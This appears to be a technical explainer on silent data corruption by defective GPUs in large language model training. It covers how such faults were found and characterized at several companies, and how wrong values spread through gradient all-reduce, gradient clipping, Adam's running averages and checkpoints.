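Aegis detected fewer incidents as ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, with 13 in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. If both halves had the same number of GPU-hours, the interval between incidents grew from about 1.3 million GPU-hours to 3.5 million. The average of 1.9 million therefore combines a higher early rate with a lower later one. A company without such monitoring might have continued at something like the earlier rate, though 18 incidents are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

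### Hardware faults that looked like software bugs

Zheng and colleagues traced the histories of 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Offline tests using real training workloads exposed ten of them. Engineers discovered the other 13 after training runs showed crashes, NaN values, error messages or poor progress. They usually suspected their own code first, and often spent days or weeks looking for a bug before they considered the hardware.

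One of these crashes came from the corrupted token count described earlier. It happened in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to one or more of many sub-networks called experts. The program reported a shape mismatch, which usually means a programmer mixed up the dimensions of two arrays.

In the other crash, a GPU computed a remainder incorrectly. The program divided each token's ID by the vocabulary size and used the remainder, which should always be smaller than the vocabulary size, to look up an entry in a table. The faulty GPU returned a value past the end of the table, and the program crashed a few lines later when it tried to read memory there. This also looked like a common programming mistake, although the code was correct.

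Operators could easily mistake crashes like these for software failures. Some of the 54 interruptions that Meta attributed to software bugs during Llama 3 training may have come from silent data corruption, but the published log is not enough to check this. A software bug can also look like a hardware fault. Lei and colleagues describe an Aegis alarm caused by a bug in the training software, which had read invalid input and then written data outside its allotted memory. Two executions of the same calculation disagreed, just as they would on a defective GPU.

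A fault that disturbs the loss without stopping the job can be even harder to recognize. ByteDance's engineers saw the loss spike during one run and restarted from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked similarly in the second run but was normal in the third and fourth. It spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at completely different steps from the earlier spikes. A bug in the code would usually have caused problems at a consistent point. The engineers stopped training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that one had a defective GPU.

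A single normal rerun is weak evidence that the hardware is sound. If the first restart had been one of the normal runs, the engineers might reasonably have treated the original spike as a passing instability and continued training. Loss spikes also occur on healthy hardware, and two healthy runs from the same checkpoint can differ slightly unless the software fixes the order of every calculation.

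In 2023, a training job at Adept hit a NaN and failed at a different step on each restart. Elsen and colleagues then saw one run continue without a NaN but with a slightly different loss from every earlier run. This worried them more than the failures, because nothing would have alerted them to it in normal training. They ran the same job separately on every machine, and within 1,000 seconds one machine gave a different result. After they replaced it, training ran for weeks without a NaN. They could not tell whether earlier runs had gone wrong in the same way without anyone noticing.

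Other searches take much longer. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines causing an error that affected only certain number formats, and some investigations at Meta lasted several days. The amount of computing a search needs depends mainly on how often the fault has a visible effect. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a fault by conventional replay takes 2.9% as much computing as the entire training run if the fault visibly changes the loss about once in 100 steps, and almost three times as much as the run if it does so once in 10,000 steps.

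## What defective GPUs do when tested one by one

Training logs record that a GPU went wrong but rarely what it computed. To find out, engineers at ByteDance repeated the same calculations on individual defective GPUs, sometimes hundreds of thousands of times. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs. Lei and colleagues tested eight faulty machines and traced some of the faults to specific parts of the chip.

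Both teams used deterministic replay, which repeats a computation under settings that make healthy hardware produce identical bits. A GPU normally adds long lists of numbers in whatever order its parallel threads finish, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. The engineers fixed the order, so even a one-bit difference between a suspect GPU and a healthy one pointed to a fault.

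### When the faults appeared

Burn-in, a period of heavy testing before deployment, exposed 25% of the confirmed cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and 40% at around one year. If these percentages refer to the 23 GPUs, they correspond to about six, six, two and nine devices. Once a GPU started to corrupt data, its error rate usually rose.

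Zheng and colleagues conclude that the damage accumulates with use, and that manufacturing defects do not explain the timing. The rising error rates and the vendor's finding that electrical resistance had drifted support this conclusion. The dates are weaker evidence because they record when someone first detected an error. Nine detections around the one-year mark could also reflect better monitoring or a new workload, such as training a different model, that triggered flaws present since manufacture.

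Either way, burn-in missed most of these GPUs. Alibaba, by contrast, found about 90% of its faulty CPUs before they entered service.

### Which calculations failed

For each GPU, Zheng and colleagues noted which kernel (a small program that performs one operation on a GPU) first gave a wrong result. Plain matrix multiplication was first on four GPUs, and a kernel for mixture-of-experts models was first on another four. FlashAttention was first on three. It is a widely used program for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. Six other kinds of kernel were each first on two GPUs.

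Matrix multiplication can be expected to expose many of the faults, because it takes up most of the computing time in training. More surprisingly, three operations that take little of the running time exposed the faults in six of the 23 GPUs: normalization (which rescales a layer's values), averaging, and "scatter" (which writes values to positions given by a list). This suggests that some faults lie in circuits that a stress test built around matrix multiplication would hardly use.

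A scatter result can be wrong by a single bit. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from ByteDance in which a flipped bit sent a token to the wrong group of experts. The program crashed about 30 operations later because two arrays had different shapes. Engineers took 14 days to find the cause by hand. The case closely resembles the shape-mismatch crash that Zheng and colleagues report, and may be the same incident.

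Zheng and colleagues then ran matrix multiplications in six number formats on the four GPUs whose first error had come from that operation. The general-purpose circuits, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, handled the 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Tensor Cores, which specialize in matrix multiplication, handled TF32 (a shortened version of 32-bit numbers), the 16-bit formats FP16 and bfloat16, and 8-bit integers.

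| GPU | 32-bit | 64-bit | bfloat16 | FP16 | TF32 | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| C | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

All four GPUs passed in bfloat16, the usual format for matrix multiplication in training. A stress test that used only this format would probably have missed their defects, although training also uses 32-bit numbers for some operations.

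Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for longer numbers fail more often because they contain more transistors. This fits the CUDA-core results but not the Tensor Core results on GPUs B and D. The Tensor Cores on those GPUs failed with 8-bit integers, the shortest format, but passed with both 16-bit formats.

### Input values and the size of the errors

The next test varied the range of the input numbers on three defective GPUs. The worst GPU gave wrong 32-bit results in every range, with errors on the order of 10,000. All its 64-bit results were wrong, and the calculation took 50 times as long as normal. The second GPU also gave wrong 32-bit results in every range, but its errors were around 0.1. The mildest case gave wrong 32-bit results only for inputs in certain ranges, with errors below 0.001. Its 64-bit error rate was below 1%.

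Lei and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in a different fault. They scaled both input matrices and repeated the calculation for many combinations of scaling factors. Errors occurred only in certain numerical ranges.

The size of the model can also affect whether a defective machine corrupts training. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) tested 12 defective machines at Amazon, each with several AI accelerators. One machine trained a model with 1,024 values per token in each layer without corruption, but corrupted a model with 2,048. Another trained the standard test model, with 2,304 values, exactly as healthy hardware did, but produced NaN on a model with 6,144. Pei and colleagues suggest that smaller models may not use the faulty circuits, or may not load the chip heavily enough to trigger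 the fault.

ByteDance's ordinary hardware monitoring showed none of this. ECC counts did not help identify the corruption, and clock frequencies and temperatures on the defective GPUs looked normal. Zheng and colleagues say the hardware error reports and performance counters also looked normal, although a calculation that takes 50 times as long as usual should be noticeable.

Heat could still play a part even when temperature readings are normal. One of Alibaba's CPUs failed only above 59°C, an ordinary working temperature. Zheng and colleagues do not report varying the temperature of a defective GPU.

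### How often a fault recurs

A defective GPU may not get the same calculation wrong every time. For each GPU, Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had triggered the alarm and counted how often the result was wrong. It was wrong in anywhere from all replays to one in a hundred million.

Lei and colleagues ran nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models, 50 times with identical settings on a GPU known to have corrupted data. Only one run showed a different loss. They traced the error to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, and the GPU returned only three distinct wrong answers: a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, and infinity.

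They estimate the error rate at 2 in a billion. This cannot be a rate per replay, because three different wrong answers for one value require at least three wrong replays, which is a rate of more than three in a million. They may instead have counted every number in the output matrix, most of which were presumably correct.

Such low rates make testing slow. If each replay has probability $p$ of producing an error, it takes roughly $3/p$ replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Detecting a fault that affects one nanoGPT run in 50 would take about 150 runs. Detecting one that affects one replay in a hundred million would take 300 million replays, which would last three and a half days at a millisecond each, or 190 years if each replay were a 20-second training step. The lowest rates must therefore refer to short pieces of computation, or be estimates.

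A fault that rare can still matter in training. According to Zhou and colleagues, a single operation often runs thousands of times in one training step. At 5,000 executions per step, an error rate of one in a hundred million would produce one error every 20,000 steps.

Adding code to trace an error can also make the error less likely. When ByteDance's engineers added code to record intermediate results, the error rates of two GPUs fell, and NaN values appeared for the first time. Zheng and colleagues think the extra code changed the timing inside the chip. A circuit in which a signal sometimes arrives too late could behave this way, but they did not show that these GPUs had such a flaw.

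### Tracing a fault to part of the chip

Lei and colleagues made the most progress with a GPU that produced errors in matrix multiplication. They compared its 768 by 2,048 output matrix with the correct one and marked every wrong entry. The errors formed a regular grid, mostly in groups of four neighboring entries. Tung and colleagues saw similar regular spacing when they simulated faults in a GPU's circuits.

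The pattern suggested that one part of the chip was at fault, since a GPU divides a large matrix among many parallel execution units. The engineers added an instruction that reported which unit had computed each wrong entry, and it was always unit 94. That unit contains both matrix circuits and more general vector circuits. Given the same inputs, only the matrix circuits gave wrong results. On another machine, the team traced a matrix multiplication fault to unit 81.

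A fault in another machine's high-bandwidth memory, the large memory next to the processor, changed one bit of a stored number without triggering an ECC alarm. The GPU had saved the number during the forward pass and read it back in the backward pass. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC mechanism itself failed. The bit might also have flipped on the way to or from memory, before the hardware computed the check bits or after it compared them.

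Rebooting can hide a memory fault, as it did for a month on the ByteDance GPU that passed every offline test right after a restart. An operator who reboots a suspect machine and tests it only once would have put this GPU back into training.

### Where the two papers differ

Zheng and colleagues write that ECC protects the memory in their machines and that memory is not the source of the corruption, but Lei and colleagues list a memory fault among their eight machines. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues elsewhere include "memory paths", the routes that data take to and from memory, among the possible sources of faults.

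Their method may also have missed memory faults. They classified each GPU by the kernel that first gave a wrong result, so an error would count against a kernel even if the kernel had calculated correctly with a corrupted number read from memory. Normal ECC counts don't rule out memory faults, since the memory error that Lei and colleagues found did not trigger ECC. That error is good evidence that memory can be a source of silent corruption, but a single case gives little indication of how often it is.

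The papers also disagree about which arithmetic circuits fail. Zheng and colleagues say that complex mathematical units fail more often than Tensor Cores, and all four GPUs in their format test handled bfloat16 correctly. But the fault in unit 94 affected matrix circuits working on bfloat16 inputs.

Chance could explain much of this. If half of all GPUs with matrix multiplication faults made errors in bfloat16, a sample of four would still contain none that did about one time in 16. If only one GPU in the two samples combined had a memory fault, it would be among the eight machines rather than the 23 GPUs about a quarter of the time. These calculations assume that the samples do not overlap, but they might, since both come from ByteDance.

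The hardware may also differ. Neither paper names the GPU models, but Zheng and colleagues describe their circuits in NVIDIA's terms, while the instruction that failed on unit 94 shares its name with one in a code library from AMD, a rival GPU maker. Zhou and colleagues say that ByteDance uses several kinds of accelerator, so the two samples could easily contain different chips, and a weakness in one design need not exist in another.

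The detection methods differed too. Aegis mainly checked matrix multiplication, attention and calculations that training repeats anyway, so it was most likely to find faults there. Three of the eight machines had attention faults, compared with three of the 23 GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found 13 of their GPUs through problems in training, which could come from any operation.

### Only detected GPUs could be studied

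Each confirmed fault is tied to one device, and sometimes to one circuit within it. The fault is intermittent, depends on the data, and can produce errors ranging from less than 0.001 to infinity. But engineers can describe only the defective GPUs they have detected, and the detection method affects every part of this description.

Zheng and colleagues confirmed a GPU as defective by repeating its workload until the error recurred. This method excludes transient faults, so their sample cannot show how common those faults are. Aegis provides better evidence because it can confirm an error by recomputing a single result, even if the GPU never produces another error. None of its 18 incidents was transient, but if 15% of all incidents were transient, a sample of 18 would still contain none about one time in 20.

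Large errors are probably overrepresented among the 23 GPUs, since more than half were found because training had visibly gone wrong. A GPU whose results are off by 0.001 is much less likely to crash a program or cause a spike in the loss. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, which do not depend on anyone noticing a problem, infinities and NaN values made up only about 1% of wrong results.

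Amazon's samples have a different bias, toward faults that routine checks can find. Pei and colleagues chose machines that had failed at least one of Amazon's stress tests. An earlier Amazon study by Ma, Pei and colleagues, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, used machines that automated fleet management had removed from service. But the GPUs that Aegis caught had all passed ByteDance's stress tests before entering service, and Zhou and colleagues report another 21 faulty machines that had passed the vendors' checks.

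Faults that almost never recur are the hardest to include. For this reason, an article on the blog Computer Architecture Today calls measuring the rate of silent corruption "a contradiction in terms". ByteDance has at least one likely example, the GPU that triggered six Aegis warnings in a month but never failed an offline test. Lei and colleagues consider it highly suspicious, but without a reproducible error they could not examine the fault or count the GPU among the 13 confirmed cases.

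## How a wrong value spreads through gradient synchronization

A defective GPU can make an error at any point in a training step. Where the error happens determines how many replicas end up with wrong weights and whether comparing the replicas would reveal it. Elsen and colleagues worked through the possibilities after their search for the defective machine at Adept. They assumed plain data parallelism, in which every machine holds a complete copy of the weights and optimizer state.

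### Errors before the all-reduce

If the GPU makes its error in the forward or backward pass, its replica computes a wrong gradient. The all-reduce adds this gradient to the correct ones and gives every replica the same wrong total. All the replicas then make the same wrong change to their weights. Their weights still match bit for bit, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. According to Elsen and colleagues, the only way to detect such an error during training is to repeat the calculation.

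Most errors probably fall into this category, because nearly all the computing happens before the update. In Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the optimizer accounts for less than 1% of step time for the larger of two coding models. If a chip were equally likely to err at any moment, at least 99% of errors would fall outside the update.

With tensor parallelism, an error can reach several GPUs before they compute any gradients. Each GPU multiplies the layer's input by its own part of the weights, and the GPUs add their partial results to get the layer's output. One wrong partial result makes the output wrong. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, this addition left each GPU with the finished output for some of the tokens. They compared defective and healthy machines just before the addition, because afterward wrong values could have spread to the other GPUs' portions. The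 next attention operation combines information from different tokens and spreads the error further. By the time of the all-reduce, one wrong multiplication may have altered a great many gradient entries, most of them slightly.

Poolside's experience suggests that even small errors can do harm here if they recur at every step. When training its larger model, Poolside used bfloat16 for a tensor-parallel sum that combined the gradients flowing back from the final layer. As the values in the model grew, the rounding error in this sum spread to the rest of the model and destabilized training, until Poolside switched the sum to 32-bit numbers. No chip was defective, but a defect that caused errors of similar size in the same place might well have had a similar effect.

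### Errors during the all-reduce

A ring all-reduce has two phases. In the first, reduce-scatter, the GPUs sum their gradients, and in the second, all-gather, they copy the totals around the ring. If a GPU adds incorrectly during reduce-scatter, all-gather delivers the same wrong total to every GPU, so the replicas again agree.

An error in the second round reaches only some of the machines. Suppose twelve machines form the ring and machine 1 holds the finished total for a chunk of the gradient. It passes the total to machine 2, which passes it to machine 3, and so on. If a number changes on the way from machine 8 to machine 9, machines 9 to 12 receive the wrong total and the other eight have the right one.

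Elsen and colleagues saw this pattern at Adept, where they regularly compared checksums, short numbers computed from each machine's weights and optimizer state. A third of the machines shared one checksum and two-thirds shared another, though the team had expected only one machine to differ from the rest. So many machines could not plausibly have made the same mistake independently, but one error partway around the ring would explain the split.

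A majority vote would not have shown which group was right. If the number in the twelve-machine example had changed between machines 2 and 3, ten of the twelve machines would have held the same wrong value.

### Errors after the all-reduce

If a GPU receives the correct average gradient but applies it incorrectly, only its own replica gets wrong weights. That replica then computes gradients for a slightly different model. Later steps do not remove the difference, because every replica applies the same update to its weights.

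Only weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, reduces the difference, and it works very slowly. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a peak learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.1. Each step would shrink the difference by the product of the two, or 0.0005%, so halving it would take about 139,000 steps.

*Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* shows, mathematically and in experiments, how replicas drift apart when errors in combining gradients lead them to make different updates. Its remedy, PAFT, periodically resynchronizes the weights, and does so more often when the replicas have drifted further apart. Resynchronizing removes differences between replicas but cannot correct an error they all share.

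Machines can check for drift by exchanging only a few bytes. Poolside periodically compares hashes (a kind of checksum) of the replicas' weights. These comparisons also exposed a software bug that had left one replica with two decay factors in 64-bit precision while the others used 32-bit. The 32-bit and 64-bit values differ by less than one part in ten million, yet the replicas drifted apart.

Elsen and colleagues expect that hardware that makes undetectable errors will probably also make a detectable one. One machine at Poolside corrupted data so badly that the norm of the combined gradient peaked at around a million. The same machine had taken part in earlier runs, where the model's values were smaller and the symptoms were subtle. So a chip can contribute bad gradients for a long time before anyone identifies it.

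The expectation is also less convincing for a defect confined to one circuit. A GPU with a faulty matrix circuit may never make an error when running a common optimizer such as Adam, which processes each weight separately. Poolside uses Muon, which relies on matrix multiplication, so comparing replicas there tests more of the chip than it would with Adam.

### Sharded optimizers

To save memory, many training systems split the optimizer state across GPUs. Each GPU updates its part of the weights and sends the result to the others, which copy any error it contains. Because the copies are identical, an error in the update becomes as hard to detect as an error in a gradient. Some systems also split the weights themselves, keeping only one copy of each between steps. Elsen and colleagues point out that this makes their checksum comparison impossible, because it requires a second copy.

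Poolside combines the two approaches. It divides the weights among the GPUs within a replica but keeps several complete replicas. One GPU computes the update for a whole weight matrix and sends the pieces to the others in its group. If that GPU makes an error, it spreads through the replica. The other replicas calculate the same update independently, so comparing hashes would show the difference.

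### One wrong entry among 1,024 replicas

How much a wrong gradient matters depends mostly on its size. Suppose that 1,024 replicas each compute 0.01 for the same gradient entry, and one of them sends a wrong value *w* instead. The average is

$$\bar g = \frac{1023 \times 0.01 + w}{1024}.$$

The replicas send their entries in bfloat16, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, and the all-reduce adds them up in 32-bit numbers. The exponent bits set the power of two that scales the number. Xia and colleagues give a rule for the effect of flipping exponent bit *j*, counting from 0 for the lowest to 7 for the highest, when the result is finite:

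$$\frac{|g_{\text{flipped}}|}{|g|} = \begin{cases} 2^{2^j} & \text{if the bit was 0} \\ 2^{-2^j} & \text{if the bit was 1} \end{cases}$$

The exponent bits of 0.01 are 01111000. Flipping bit 2 multiplies the number by 2⁴ and gives 0.16. Flipping bit 7 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸ and gives about 3.4 × 10³⁶.

The table shows how these errors are affected by gradient clipping, a common safeguard that scales down the whole gradient if its norm exceeds a threshold. In the table, the threshold is 1 and the correct gradient has a norm of 0.5.

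| Value from the faulty replica | Average | Gradient norm | Result of clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct) | 0.01000 | 0.5 | No change |
| −0.01 (flipped sign) | 0.00998 | Lower by less than one part in a million | No change |
| 0.16 (flipped exponent bit 2) | 0.01015 | Higher by six parts in a million | No change |
| 3.4 × 10³⁶ (flipped top exponent bit) | 3.3 × 10³³ | Infinite, because the calculation overflows | Every entry becomes 0 |
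| Infinity | Infinity | Infinite | This entry becomes NaN, all others 0 |
| NaN | NaN | NaN | Every entry becomes NaN |

Only the top exponent bit, of the number's sixteen bits, can change the average by more than 1.5% when it flips. Four of the exponent bits are 1, and flipping any of them shrinks the value toward zero, which lowers the average by about 0.1%. If the software rounds the average back to bfloat16, the sign error disappears because neighboring bfloat16 numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart.

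The top exponent bit is 0 in every bfloat16 number with magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all gradient entries, so flipping it almost always makes the entry enormous. For example, 0.01 becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁶. Averaging over more replicas does not help, because the result is still enormous after dividing by any realistic number of replicas. The other 1,023 replicas' correct values are also lost to rounding, because a 32-bit number of that size is too coarse to register the addition of 0.01. A median would not have this weakness, but all-reduce computes a sum.

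Real errors can involve more than one flipped bit, and a defective GPU may corrupt many gradient entries at once. Each entry in the average still follows the same arithmetic.

### What gradient clipping does to the error

To clip a gradient, the software first computes its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the software multiplies every entry by $\tau$ divided by the norm. In the example, a flipped sign or an entry of 0.16 barely changes the norm, so clipping does not correct the error and monitoring the norm would not reveal it.

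With the top exponent bit flipped, the average is 3.3 × 10³³. Its square is far above the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the gradient norm overflows to infinity. Clipping multiplies the gradient by the threshold divided by the norm, which is now 0, so every entry becomes zero. Any entry above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ in the average has the same effect.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) observed this when they injected faults on a single GPU. They note that one bad replica in a distributed run could waste a whole step's work on thousands of devices, but they did not test this.

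Calculating the norm in a format with a larger range would avoid the overflow, but clipping to a threshold of 1 would still reduce the wrong entry only to 1, which is 100 times its correct value, and shrink every other entry to almost nothing. The effect would be milder with a gradient norm of a million, like the one at Poolside, where clipping to the same threshold would make the correct entries a million times smaller.

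If an entry is itself infinite, multiplying it by zero gives NaN. The affected weight becomes NaN at the next update and then corrupts the forward pass on every replica.

A NaN from one replica is worse. Any sum that includes NaN is NaN, so the 1,023 correct values make no difference. The gradient norm also becomes NaN, and clipping then multiplies every entry by NaN. Unless the software checks for this and skips the update, one NaN ruins every weight on every replica in a single step, though this failure is easy to notice.

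Clipping can also introduce an error when every gradient entry is correct. When the gradient is split across GPUs, each GPU computes the sum of squares for its part, and another all-reduce combines the sums. If one GPU gets its sum wrong, all of them may scale the gradient by the wrong factor.

An alternative is to limit each gradient entry separately. If every replica applied a limit of 0.05 before the all-reduce, the huge value in the example would become 0.05 and the average would be 0.01004. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* found that a suitable limit reduced the damage on defective hardware, but the limit did not prevent NaN values and could make training worse on healthy hardware.

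### How long the optimizer retains the error

A wrong gradient continues to affect training after its own step, because the optimizer keeps running averages. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps one average of each weight's gradients, $m$, and another of their squares, $v$. Leaving out weight decay and a correction for the first few steps, it computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2,$$

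$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient after clipping, $\theta$ the weight, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. At each step, the contribution of an old gradient shrinks by the decay factor $\beta$, so its half-life in steps is

$$k_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \beta}.$$

Xia and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.9 and $\beta_2$ to 0.95, while Altenbernd and colleagues use 0.9 and 0.999. An error's contribution to Adam's moving averages halves in about 7 steps with 0.9, 14 with 0.95 and 693 with 0.999. A very large error affects the size of the updates for even longer, because Adam divides by the square root of $v$. The square root takes twice as long to halve, about 27 steps with 0.95 and 1,386 with 0.999.

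Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 0.01, so the weight moves by one learning rate per step. Then a single wrong gradient of 1 arrives, as when clipping works without overflow. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, the error raises $\sqrt{v}$ so much that the weight moves at less than half its normal speed for about 100 steps. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, $\sqrt{v}$ rises less, and the weight first moves 3.3 times as fast as normal. It stays too fast for about 14 steps, then becomes too slow, and takes about 1,200 steps to get back to half its normal speed.

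If the norm overflows and clipping sets the gradient to zero, the optimizer still updates the weights using $m$ alone. With Xia and colleagues' settings, every weight whose gradient had been steady would move in the same direction as before, with a step about 92% as large. One such step probably does little harm, although Altenbernd and colleagues warn that the old direction may be out of date and that the harm could be greater where the loss is very sensitive to the weights.

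Without clipping, the squared gradient can make $v$ infinite. The average then stays infinite, because multiplying it by the decay factor of 0.95 doesn't make it finite, and dividing by it makes every later update zero. Altenbernd and colleagues saw training stall completely this way after they turned clipping off.

A small error that recurs at every step can also have a lasting effect. For example, if a weight has settled where its average gradient is zero, and a defective replica then reports that weight's gradient 0.15 too high at every step, the average becomes too high by about 0.00015. The weight moves until the correct gradients cancel this bias, and it stays at the wrong value for as long as the fault lasts. The error hardly changes the gradient norm, so it does not trigger clipping. Real defects are usually less regular, because they depend on the data and often come and go.

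### Errors saved in checkpoints

*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that a wrong value carries over into every later training step, because each step starts from the state the previous one produced. Checkpoints contain the weights and normally also Adam's running averages, so restarting from a checkpoint made after the error brings the error back. Waiting before the restart does not help, because the half-lives are measured in training steps, not hours. Engineers have to return to a checkpoint from before the first error, but they often do not know when that error occurred. Elsen and colleagues recommend going back far enough to be confident that the checkpoint is clean.

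If only one replica has drifted, a restart can either fix the problem or spread it. At Poolside, the machines of a single replica write the checkpoint, and after a restart one replica reads it and sends the weights to all the others. This corrects the drifted replica if a healthy one wrote the checkpoint. Otherwise, every replica receives the same wrong weights, and later comparisons between replicas won't reveal the error. Comparing hashes just before each save would reduce this risk.

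### Errors in the network

Gradients cross the network at every step, but Lei and colleagues found no silent corruption from communication in 35 million GPU-hours. They suggest this is because communication has several layers of error detection, while arithmetic circuits have few. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues assumed that communication did not corrupt data, noting that copying data between machines involves no arithmetic and that their machines had always passed communication tests.

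Network links use check values much as ECC does. If a packet does not match its check value on arrival, a reliable connection resends it.

However, ByteDance's monitoring was better suited to finding errors in calculations than in transfers, because it found most incidents by comparing two executions of the same calculation. If a number changed on its way to the GPU, both executions would use the wrong number and their results would match. The team also occasionally repeated whole training tasks, which could have exposed such errors but cannot rule them out.

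The checksum pattern at Adept is evidence that communication errors occur, since the second round of an all-reduce only copies data. The error may have happened in memory or a buffer rather than on the cable. Data pass through both before the sender computes the check value and after the receiver verifies it, and a bit that flips there can escape the check. Overall, the evidence suggests that communication errors are less common than calculation errors.

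Even a perfect link check cannot detect a value that was wrong before the GPU sent it. If a defective GPU computes 0.16 instead of 0.01, the sender calculates the check value from 0.16, and the receiver confirms that 0.16 arrived intact. The link check also misses addition errors in the first round of the all-reduce, because each machine adds its own numbers to those it received and sends the total with a new check value calculated from that total.

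Google spread the training of Gemini 2.5 over several data centers, and the replicas combined their gradients at every step. A wrong gradient from one data center would therefore reach the others within the same step. Longer routes also pass through more network equipment, where data could change between checks. If each data center sums its own gradients and sends only the total, the others cannot trace an error to a particular chip.

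When Google's software repeats a suspicious step, it avoids this problem by comparing checksums of each chip's intermediate results, which show where the calculation first went wrong. But an entry of 0.16 instead of 0.01 would probably not trigger a repeat, because it would hardly affect the training metrics.

Long distances also make reliable connections slower, because the sender has to wait for confirmations and resend lost packets. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) proposes a method that tolerates missing packets instead, while keeping the average gradient unbiased and limiting how far the replicas drift apart. Such a method could also handle packets that fail a link check, since the receiver can discard them and treat them as lost. It would not help with a wrong gradient from a defective GPU, because the packet carrying it passes the check.

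## Training the same model on defective and healthy machines

At Amazon, Ma and colleagues trained identical models in pairs, one on a machine that silently corrupted data and the other on a healthy machine. This let them measure how defective hardware affects a model over thousands of training steps, which tests of single calculations can't show.

The 15 defective machines, each with several accelerators, had failed Amazon's routine tests. Those tests put a heavy load on the communication links and arithmetic circuits and include a small training run with known correct outputs. Some of the machines had passed at first and failed only after doing training work. The team paired each defective machine with a healthy one and fixed the order of all calculations, as in deterministic replay, so any difference within a pair had to come from the defective machine.

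### How overwriting isolates the errors

An error in one layer also makes the outputs of later layers wrong, so Ma and colleagues overwrote values on the defective machine with correct ones from the healthy machine. They did this inside each layer in one experiment, after each step in another, and not at all in a third.

In the first experiment, the researchers checked the two blocks in each layer, an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After each block, the healthy machine compared the two machines' outputs, and its output replaced the defective machine's before the next block began. The researchers did the same with the gradients in the backward pass. Any mismatch therefore came from the block that had just run. The copying slowed training and used memory, so they trained a 16-layer model, half the size of Meta's Llama 3 8B, on small batches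 of 16 text sequences.

To study whole gradients, the researchers used the full 32 layers and batches of 256 sequences. The defective machine completed the forward and backward passes without correction, so errors could accumulate within a step. The researchers compared its gradient with the correct one, let the optimizer update the weights, and then overwrote the defective machine's weights with the healthy machine's. Both machines therefore started each step from the same weights, so each comparison contained only errors from that step.

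The last experiment used the same model without overwriting, so errors carried over from step to step as in ordinary training. The team tracked how far the weights and the loss diverged between the defective and healthy machines.

### Errors in the output of a layer

Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in the first experiment, at very different rates. On machine 11, 2.9% of the values in the attention output were wrong in the forward pass. On machine 10 the share was 0.5%, on machine 1 about 16 in a million, and on machine 14 less than one in ten billion. Machine 15 made errors only in the backward pass of the feed-forward blocks, where about seven values in a quadrillion were wrong. The breakdown by layer suggests this amounted to five wrong values in the entire run.

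These averages don't show how the error rate changed over time. Machines 7 and 14 made no errors most of the time, then many in a burst. On machines 10 and 11, the error rate peaked in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts a heavier load on the system.

The relative size of the errors also differed between machines. Ma and colleagues divided each error by the correct value, averaged the results over the wrong values in an output, and reported the highest average for each machine. In the backward pass of the feed-forward blocks, that average was about 0.02 on machine 15 and almost ten trillion on machine 9. The ratio can be that large when the correct value is close to zero, so the wrong values on machine 9 were not necessarily enormous.

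### The noise-to-signal ratio of the gradient

For the second experiment, the team measured the error in the whole gradient with a worst-case noise-to-signal ratio,

$$R = \max_j \frac{\lVert g'_j - g_j \rVert}{\lVert g_j \rVert},$$

where $g_j$ is the correct gradient at step $j$ and $g'_j$ is the defective machine's. The numerator is the norm of the error, the denominator is the norm of the correct gradient, and $R$ is the highest ratio at any step.

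Machine 11 had the highest ratio, 5.1%. Machines 1 and 14 reached 3.7%, and ten of the 15 stayed at or below 1.1%. All 15 had a ratio above zero, including the three that had made no errors in the first experiment, although machine 3's ratio was only about one part in a quadrillion.

A ratio of 5.1% means the gradient's length was wrong by at most 5.1% and its direction by at most 2.9 degrees. The update as a whole would still reduce the loss about as well as the correct one. The relative error in a single entry could be much larger, because the ratio doesn't show how the error is distributed. In a gradient with eight billion entries and a norm of 1, a typical entry is about 0.00001. If the whole error of 0.051 fell on one entry, that entry would be wrong by more than 4,000 times its typical size, and Adam would apply a badly distorted update to that weight.

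### Weights drift while the loss looks normal

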